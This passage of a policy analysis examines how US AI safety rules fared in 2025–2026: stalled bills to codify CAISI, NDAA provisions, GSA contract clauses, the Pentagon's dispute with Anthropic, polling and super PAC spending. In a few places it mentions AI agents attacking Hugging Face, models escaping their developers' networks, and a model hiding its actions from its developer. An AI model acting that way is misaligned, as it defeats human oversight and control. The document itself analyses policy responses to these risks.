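Some changes favored the advocates. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its auditing provisions and narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more reserved in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Sponsors readily gave up safety language, and some protections too, while the compulsory duties in their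 bills grew.

### Committee votes without a law

By December 2026 Congress had been considering bills to put the institute into statute for more than two years and had passed none. House Science approved one, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, in September 2024. The bill the committee approved unanimously in June 2026 uses most of that title as a section heading. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, then pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

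A unanimous committee vote shows that few members object to a bill, but leaders may still not spend time on it. The House Science Committee also reached unanimity partly by postponing the hard question of funding. Its chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money for the center but wanted to authorize it "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte and Trahan had meanwhile put codification in the same draft as preemption, which many members opposed.

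The delay probably has more to do with priorities and bargaining than with hostility to the center. A short standalone bill would avoid the fight over state laws, and supporters could also try to attach the measure to the annual defense bill. The next House may be more receptive. Two days after the November election, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wanted the new Congress to act on safety standards.

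A bill to codify CAISI has an advantage over the federal floor that Democrats proposed in November because Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, has asked for it. Kratsios has also told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Trump might well sign a bill that would increase the center's budget and keep it running longer. He has less reason to accept one that would require the center to publish its evaluations, since his officials stopped it from doing so.

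## The case for presenting AI safety as national security

Congress has never established CAISI in law, but in December 2024 it did so for a related office, the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA). A year later it told the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). In June 2026 Trump let the NSA's director decide which models the administration's new testing program would cover. Some advocates conclude from this that AI safety policies last longer when their supporters present them as national security.

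Advocates who present AI safety as national security do so partly because both parties regularly vote to fund defense and intelligence. Defense and intelligence agencies also have budgets, career staff and legal powers that outlast any one president. And security officials already work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so advocates don't have to persuade them that these threats matter.

The best evidence for this view is an order Biden signed in August 2023, less than three months before the AI order, to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. Trump revoked the AI order but left the Treasury's investment rules in place. In December 2025 Congress gave those restrictions a firmer basis in statute and authorized $150 million a year for two years to run them, 15 times CAISI's budget. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of national security language. The investment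 order was aimed at China, while the AI order's main reporting duty fell on American developers. Restricting investment also had support in both parties before Biden acted.

### A bill that passes every year

The practical route is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee counts the fiscal 2027 bill as the 66th in an annual series. Congressional leaders treat it as a bill that must pass, so members attach measures that would never get a vote alone. Kraus, formerly of the Center for AI Policy, found that most federal AI legislation enacted since ChatGPT's release had passed this way.

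The practice long predates its use for AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the Nunn-Lugar program, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons, began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill. The fiscal 2019 defense authorization act effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

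The annual defense bill also lets Congress add to a rule gradually. The fiscal 2024 act required the Defense Department to brief Congress whenever it changed its policy on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports on these weapons through 2029. The fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days whenever officials waive the policy.

### What Congress kept and what it dropped

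Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. Many of its nearly two dozen AI provisions are meant to speed up military use of the technology, but the law firm WilmerHale called the act "not all gas, no brakes" in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

Section 1533 requires a Defense Department team to write a standard method for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* says the group helped this section survive the final negotiations and describes it as giving oversight a "durable institutional footing". The team's mandate runs until the end of 2030, almost two years into the next presidential term. But the team has until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems, and a system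 counts as major only if it is past the research stage and at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues warned that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users.

Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. An earlier version of the bill defined the term, but the final version does not. The committee must write a policy on evaluating such systems and reducing their risks, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It has no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the committee, no public document showed whether the department had created it. The committee expires in December 2027, so it can last at most about 21 months, half a year longer than Biden's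 order.

Security language did not get every measure enacted. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. It was part of the defense bill that the Senate passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. The House version did not include it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill, as Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) had predicted.

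The defense bill also left out preemption of state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Most advocates were relieved, but the episode also showed the risk of relying on must-pass bills, which can carry a ban on state safety laws as easily as a safety rule.

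### The bill for fiscal 2027

According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense bill by mid-October 2026, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version. Senate Democrats had refused to open debate in July, citing the war with Iran and the bill's cost.

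Its most prominent AI measures are three bills on chip exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms that help detect smuggling. Rocco explains in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to buy chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. Much of the technology industry opposes all three bills.

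On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bills to the defense package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress was expected to release the final text within days. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connects Congress's sudden interest to a scandal at Nvidia, so security arguments may explain only part of it.

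| Measure | Defense bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute for the NSA's AI Security Center | Fiscal 2025 | Law |
| Assessment of military AI models | Fiscal 2026 | Law; method due June 2027 |
| Committee on artificial general intelligence | Fiscal 2026 | Law; expires December 2027 |
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | Fiscal 2026 | Law |
| Priority for American chip buyers | Fiscal 2026 | Dropped |
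| Preemption of state AI laws | Fiscal 2026 | Dropped |
| Reporting of AI incidents in the Defense Department | Fiscal 2027 | In committee drafts |
| Three chip export bills | Fiscal 2027 | Leaders agreed to include them |

None of the safety measures enacted so far replaces the reports that Biden's order required from every developer of the largest models. These measures mostly govern the AI that the military and intelligence agencies use. Chip limits could slow Chinese developers, but they do not require American companies to test anything. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 comes a little closer. It would have the Defense Department set reporting requirements for its large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

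### How the list of risks changed

The move toward security language began under Biden. A senior administration official called the October 2024 national security memorandum a "formal charter for the AI Safety Institute", according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Biden told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before release, to check for capabilities that might threaten national security. He also told it to work with the NSA on rapid classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

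Trump's officials then changed the stated purpose. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the institute's mission had been to help "define and advance the science of AI safety", whereas CAISI's was to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". In March 2025 NIST also told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

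The table compares the risks themselves. Its first column includes the tasks in Biden's order because Commerce set up the institute to support them.

| Risk | Institute and 2023 order | CAISI's duties, June 2025 | House Science bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Adversaries' AI models | Not named | Named | Named |
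| Loss of human control | Named | Not named | Not named, but the list is open-ended |
| Discrimination | Named, mainly as work for other agencies | Not named | Not named |

Cyber and biological risks stayed in all three, and foreign models were added. Discrimination and loss of control were dropped. CAISI also stopped publishing its model evaluations.

The control problem probably dropped out partly because of how security officials think. A mid-June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) lists seven threats to AI systems, including tampering, model theft, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers. Most of them involve a hostile person. A model that hides its actions from its own developer does not fit easily on that list. A reader commenting on Leicht's post on safety strategy wrote that safety concerns the harm we might do to others, while security concerns what might be done to us.

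The same reader thought advocates could close this gap by describing advanced AI as "a potential adversary in its own right". Congress has moved some way in that direction with bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which covers loss of control. Cyber testing is useful here too, because a model that can break into a well-defended network may also be able to escape its developer's network.

Fairness also survived in the fiscal 2026 defense act. Kraus notes that Section 6602 requires every intelligence agency to track the "safety, fairness, transparency, accountability" and other qualities of its AI systems. Congress passed the act nine months after NIST had told its partners to drop much the same words. However, the requirement covers the agencies' own systems, and there is little reason to expect the public to see what they find.

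### Leicht's objection to a new name

Leicht expected none of this to help much if advocates kept the same demands, because "people aren't that stupid". If the head of "AI security" asked members of Congress for limits on open models and warned them about loss of control, they would recognize the former head of "AI safety" and ask what had changed. Leicht did not think "security sounds great to Republicans" would be a good answer.

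In his view, adding secure data centers and tough export controls to the old list of demands had failed because bipartisan support "has to be bought" with real concessions. He also thought that many advocates, having warned for years against treating AI as a military contest, could hardly adopt the language of security while keeping that warning in their platform.

CAISI's history supports him more than it first appears to. Trump's officials chose its new name and changed its agenda along with it, so the continued testing of American models only looks like a successful rebranding.

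Advocates can reply that many of them were always concerned about security. Biden's AI order already covered weapons and cyberattacks, so raising those threats now is not a new position. This reply works better for advocates worried mainly about misuse than for those who think the greatest danger is a system that no one, including the American military, controls.

Events have also persuaded officials where wording had not. The administration drafted its testing order only after Mythos appeared, more than a year after the debate over names began. Security language may therefore help most once a threat is visible, because it gives officials a familiar way to act.

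### Criteria that nobody outside can check

Security agencies keep secrets, and the June 2026 order classified the threshold for its testing program. Stephen Pimentel attacked this from the right in The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026). He accepted that the cyber threat was real and that the agencies might be competent and honest, but he objected that the order moved decisions away from NIST's open way of working and toward officials whom the public could not question. "How much technical judgment should a republic outsource to its security bureaucracy?" he asked. Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that by August members of Congress were also criticizing the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

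Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could itself help someone make one. But officials could safely publish who runs the tests, how many models they have examined, and what happens after a bad result.

The defense act already has a rule of this kind. When the Defense Department waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must send Congress an unclassified notice that gives the reason, describes the weapon and states how long the waiver is expected to last. Officials can put sensitive details in a classified annex. Congress could require similar notices about model testing, but the weapons notices go only to congressional committees, so it would also have to make the testing notices public.

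Secrecy may also make a program less durable. If voters, researchers and smaller companies cannot see what the testing achieves, few of them will defend it when a president wants to end it. A president could even let the program weaken for some time before anyone outside noticed.

### Security and the race with China

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects from the left to the national security framing. It argues that Trump has presented regulation as a way to lose an arms race, and that fear of China has made rapid development look inevitable. It traces part of the problem to Biden's 2024 memorandum, which recast a plan for public research computing as a project for national competitiveness. The plan was originally meant to counter the concentration of power in a few companies.

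Supporters of the chip bills use the same language. Senator Jim Banks, who leads the AI OVERWATCH Act, said the United States was in an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party and that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority" (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). Advocates who win chip limits with that argument will find it harder to ask American companies to slow down.

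In his January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The same department will carry out section 1533, and Kraus thought the result might be less concerned with safety than the law's text suggests. Congress can require an assessment, but officials who prioritize speed will decide how strict it is.

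One reply is that safety helps the military move faster. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. This argument may persuade military leaders, but it accepts speed as the goal and gives no reason to hold back a system that works well but is dangerous. Another reply is that chip limits could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. They could, but none of the three bills would require companies to use the extra time that way.

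The framing's supporters have a better answer in the history of nuclear weapons, because governments that treated those weapons as a security problem sometimes cooperated with their rivals. The Nunn-Lugar program is an example, although it began as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and China is not collapsing. Another reader of Leicht's post cited research on scientists who campaigned for a nuclear test ban in the 1950s and found that they had to support the nuclear deterrent, rather than question it, to influence policy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban in 1963, but both kept building weapons.

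## The case for putting safety terms into government contracts

Because OMB kept many of Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI, some advocates hoped to achieve more through government purchasing than through regulation. An agency can demand test results or incident reports as a condition of sale without a new law. A contract signed before an election still binds both sides afterward. A developer that has to meet a safety standard for government customers may find it cheaper to meet it for everyone.

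However, developers can sell the government a separate product. Anthropic has supplied national security agencies with special models called Claude Gov since March 2025. By January 2026 the Pentagon's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A contract term about which requests a model must answer or refuse may therefore never affect private customers, though terms about how the company tests new models or protects their weights are harder to limit to one buyer.

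### One clause from guidance to renewal

On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from, published a draft clause for AI suppliers, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). One paragraph of it is close to what safety advocates want. It would give suppliers seven days to tell the government about any change they identified that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" affecting lawful use or the quality of answers. They would also have to explain why they made the change, how they evaluated it and what harm might follow.

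A safety term in a federal contract starts with OMB's memo on buying AI, which OMB can rewrite on its own, as it did in April 2025. GSA then writes a standard clause that its contracting officers insert, and it can rewrite that too. GSA first postponed the clause to a later update of its contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 17 June it published a heavily revised draft, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

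The March draft also let an agency and a supplier agree to remove the safety notice from an order, because the notice was in one of the paragraphs they could revise. A supplier that disliked the notice would have to persuade only one buyer, who might be in a hurry and have little interest in it. The list of negotiable paragraphs did not include those on incident reporting and ideological neutrality.

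Once the contract was running, officials could ignore the notices they received. If they took one seriously, they could suspend use of the system until the supplier fixed the problem. They could also ask the supplier to follow any OMB directive on AI issued during the contract, so a new administration could change the terms without waiting for renewal.

GSA can also change existing contracts. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned in April that companies already on GSA's list would have 60 days to accept the new clause or risk losing their contracts. Federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience, and at renewal an agency can drop a term or choose another supplier. A signed contract therefore does much more to stop a supplier from abandoning a safety term than to stop a new administration from removing it.

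An administration that cared about safety could use the same flexibility. Under the March draft, officials could test a deployed system at any time against their own benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, and keep those benchmarks secret from the company.

### Neutrality and "any lawful Government purpose"

Much of the March draft served aims other than safety. Following Trump's July 2025 order against "ideological agendas" in AI, it required suppliers to make commercial efforts to keep their systems truthful, nonpartisan and free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A supplier that lost a contract for breaking these principles would have to pay reasonable costs of removing the system. The draft set no similar charge for failing to report a weakened safeguard.

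The draft also gave the government a license to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse a request on the basis of its supplier's discretionary policies, although the supplier would not have to retrain it. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would override a supplier's terms, even ones the government had accepted earlier. Suppliers would have had to report when they weakened their safeguards, but would have lost the right to enforce many of the limits they had set themselves.

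GSA retreated from the broad license in June and added a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The law firm PilieroMazza noted that the new version covered only contracts in which a language model processes government data. For those contracts, however, it reached further down the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) pointed out that its duties would extend to developers that had not signed the main contract, which matters because many agencies buy AI through other companies. In August, contractors still objected in CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that the clause departed from normal commercial practice.

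### States as buyers

States buy AI too, and California already attaches conditions to its contracts. Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional in 2024 that an executive order from Governor Newsom made bidders for state contracts document all their uses of generative AI. Ball thought such paperwork would accumulate whether or not a use was risky. Like Biden's order, Newsom's can be withdrawn by a successor, and he leaves office in January 2027. A purchasing rule passed by the legislature would be harder to remove.

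State purchasing rules are better protected from federal preemption than state regulations, because courts distinguish between a state that takes part in a market and one that regulates it. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let a cement plant owned by South Dakota serve the state's residents first during a shortage, although a law forcing private plants to do so would probably have been unconstitutional. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require contractors on a cleanup project to accept a union agreement, because the agency was managing its own project.

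But a state cannot turn every regulation into a purchasing rule. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck the policy down because the state was punishing the companies' past conduct, which federal law already covered. California could probably demand test results for a model that its hospitals are about to use. If it refused to buy anything from a developer that lacked a safety framework for models the state never uses, a court might well treat the refusal as regulation, which a federal law preempting state AI rules could then override.

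Congress could also expressly preempt purchasing rules, but both the FRONTIER Act and the preemption bill that Trump requested in his December 2025 order would exempt them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could enforce these limits only as contract terms, because it could neither see how the department used Claude nor shut down a model already in use. The department had not treated the limits as a security risk, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

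That fall, officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and kill targets by itself, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

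Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Republicans had objected when Biden used the same law only to require reports.

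Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump, who called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defense. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

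Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. The next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed.

The department's case was partly about who should decide how the military fights. Hegseth said other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over his department. Voters can at least hold elected leaders responsible for military decisions. Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael feared the company might disable its software. Anthropic answered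 that it had never objected to a particular operation, had no means of disabling a deployed model, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the laws required challenges to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California suspended the measures before her. The administration then removed its labels and let employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, which MeriTalk reported still kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

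The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defense procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person", even with good motives |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
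| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the contractor boycott and most agency bans | Kept Claude out of the department's systems and defense contracts |

Lin called the broader measures "illegal and baseless". She pointed out that agencies had kept discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which news reports said the NSA had begun to use. But she also wrote that the Defense Department was free to choose its AI supplier, so Anthropic's victory gave it no right to keep its safety terms in a defense contract.

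The appeals court's majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that the lack of a switch for disabling Claude did not settle the matter, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one through training. Judge Gregory Katsas described in the majority opinion the "deeply sobering prospect" of restricted models failing during military operations (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

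Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and she warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. Hegseth celebrated the ruling with the words "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", and Anthropic said it remained confident in its position, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

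On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

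In this dispute the safety terms were the seller's, and the government used its position as a buyer to try to remove them. The terms had been in place for about two years without causing trouble, but that did not protect them once the department's leaders changed their minds. Under "all lawful uses", the law is the only limit on what the military may do with a model, so advocates who want to rule out autonomous killing or mass surveillance under such contracts will need Congress to forbid it.

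### How much leverage a buyer has

Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, which is 1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion, the company size used earlier to measure state fines. The agreement was probably a small share of Anthropic's own revenue too. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, its total revenue must be higher than that, so the agreement made up less than 5% of it.

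Going by Anthropic's own estimate of lost revenue, made for a lawsuit, the sanctions threatened at least 20 times as much revenue as the agreement could bring in, because they reached private customers. This suggests that most of the pressure came from the threat to Anthropic's other business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the label, and defense contractors began looking for ways to drop Claude. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. But he can still make a smaller, serious threat, because the appeals court's ruling lets the department keep a supplier out of other companies' defense work.

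Without such threats, a buyer's leverage depends on the profit a supplier would lose by walking away. If half of the $100 million were profit, the supplier would have a financial reason to accept terms that cost it up to $50 million a year. Incident reports, notices of weakened safeguards and access for government testers should cost far less. Delaying a major model for several months could cost far more, so the supplier would probably refuse or offer the government a separate version.

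A defense contract brings prestige and access to classified work as well as money. But Anthropic gave up those benefits to keep two restrictions, and a developer that objected as strongly to a safety term could do the same. The government has more leverage when several companies can do the job. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because, as he told the company, he had many other suppliers. An agency that insisted on safety terms would need at least one capable developer willing to accept them.

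## The case for a coalition across both parties

Safety terms in a government contract last only as long as officials want to keep them, and elections replace those officials. Some advocates therefore think AI rules won't last long in any legal form unless politicians in both parties would lose something by dropping them. In February 2025, Leicht explained why politicians at the time would lose almost nothing by dropping such rules.

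Voters told pollsters that they favored safety regulation, but AI safety did not appear when they ranked the issues they cared about. Neither party had made AI safety part of its platform, so it was hurt by its association with Democrats but did not gain when they won. Advocates also lacked an inexpensive measure to pass through what Leicht called "Secret Congress", the bipartisan lawmaking that happens while few voters are watching. Their demands could look expensive, hostile to deregulation and risky in the competition with China, while their opponents could tie their case to popular causes such as economic growth and cutting bureaucracy.

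He also thought the methods of 2023 had stopped working. That year, politicians knew they didn't understand AI, and they welcomed experts who explained it and warned about it. By 2025, many believed they already understood it, and an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

### How voters rank AI

Large majorities of adults still support AI safety rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 91% called guardrails on AI important, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even at the price of slower progress, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

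How highly people rank AI as an issue depends on how pollsters ask. When Gallup (2026) asked adults in May to name the country's most important problem in their own words, almost nobody mentioned technology. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and AI did not make the published list. AI ranked much higher when the pollster AP-NORC asked about it by name in October.

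| Poll in 2026 | Question | AI or technology | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | Most important problem, in own words | Under 0.5% | Government or poor leadership, 26% |
| Pew Research Center, July | One issue for candidates to discuss, in own words | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | Economy, 85%; war with Iran, 64% |
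| Gallup, October | "Extremely important" to their vote | Data center construction, 30% | Iran, 47% |

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that on election day about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the top issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, which left about 3 in 10 for all other issues. In a spring survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, with hardly any difference between the parties.

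So the first gap Leicht identified remains open. A member of Congress who votes against a testing bill will disappoint most constituents, but few of them will change their vote over it. The 35% in the October poll is fairly high for a subject that drew little attention in 2025, though respondents may have been thinking of jobs or electricity prices.

### No party owns the subject

In Pew Research Center's July survey, 22% of adults agreed with Democrats on AI policy, 23% with Republicans and 51% with neither. The next highest share for "neither" among the twelve issues was 33%, on the budget deficit. Either party could still claim the issue of AI, but neither would break a commitment to its voters by dropping it. Democrats may have begun to claim it with the plans they published in November, but it is too early for polls to show any effect.

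Some AI measures now take little political effort to win support for, as the wide backing for Illinois's audit law and the House bill on the federal testing center showed. A rule that could stop a model's release would take far more effort, and it would be hard to pass quietly now that the industry pays for election campaigns about AI.

### Conservatives who want rules

The group Humans First organized the May 2026 letter in which Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked for mandatory testing, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn describes the group as conservative, but it employs Alex McCoy as head of its "Left Coalition", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

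Many conservatives hold this position for different reasons than most AI safety advocates do. Kahn mentions fears about jobs, schools and children's mental health, opposition to nearby data centers, and a suspicion among many religious Christians that AI is a "false god". In a poll the Future of Life Institute released the same week, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules and may have worded its questions favorably, but Quinnipiac's 86% among all adults also suggests wide Republican support.

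Elected Republicans have mostly defended the states. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah stood up for state AI laws while Trump was trying to override them. Some former officials have also crossed party lines. Dean Ball, who advised Trump's White House, co-wrote an article with Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's. That is a good sign for the quality of the debate, but neither man faces primary voters as elected officials do.

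So far, conservative supporters have been better at blocking measures than at passing them. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, credited Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn with voicing the popular opposition that persuaded 99 senators to strike the moratorium on state laws. Conservative supporters got much less on testing. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined David Sacks in lobbying Trump against even a voluntary program, and the order Trump signed in June called only for voluntary testing. Sacks had reportedly warned him that a later administration could easily make the testing mandatory, which is roughly what the letter's signers wanted.

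### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

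*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from campaign finance records that the networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the New York Assembly member behind the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in the Democratic primary in Manhattan's 12th District. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.

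Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, who wrote a safety law, but Lasher did not oppose such laws. Public First lost despite spending nearly twice as much as its rival. The result is hard to read as a verdict on AI safety, since voters could support it by choosing either man.

Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* had warned against this kind of fight in late 2025. He wanted supporters of safety rules and supporters of fast development to strike a "grand bargain": federal safety rules in return for preemption. He feared that party politics would otherwise absorb both groups, and asked them to think twice before "unleashing your PAC onto someone almost as optimistic about technology as yourself".

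After the primaries the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Sledge. The people Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

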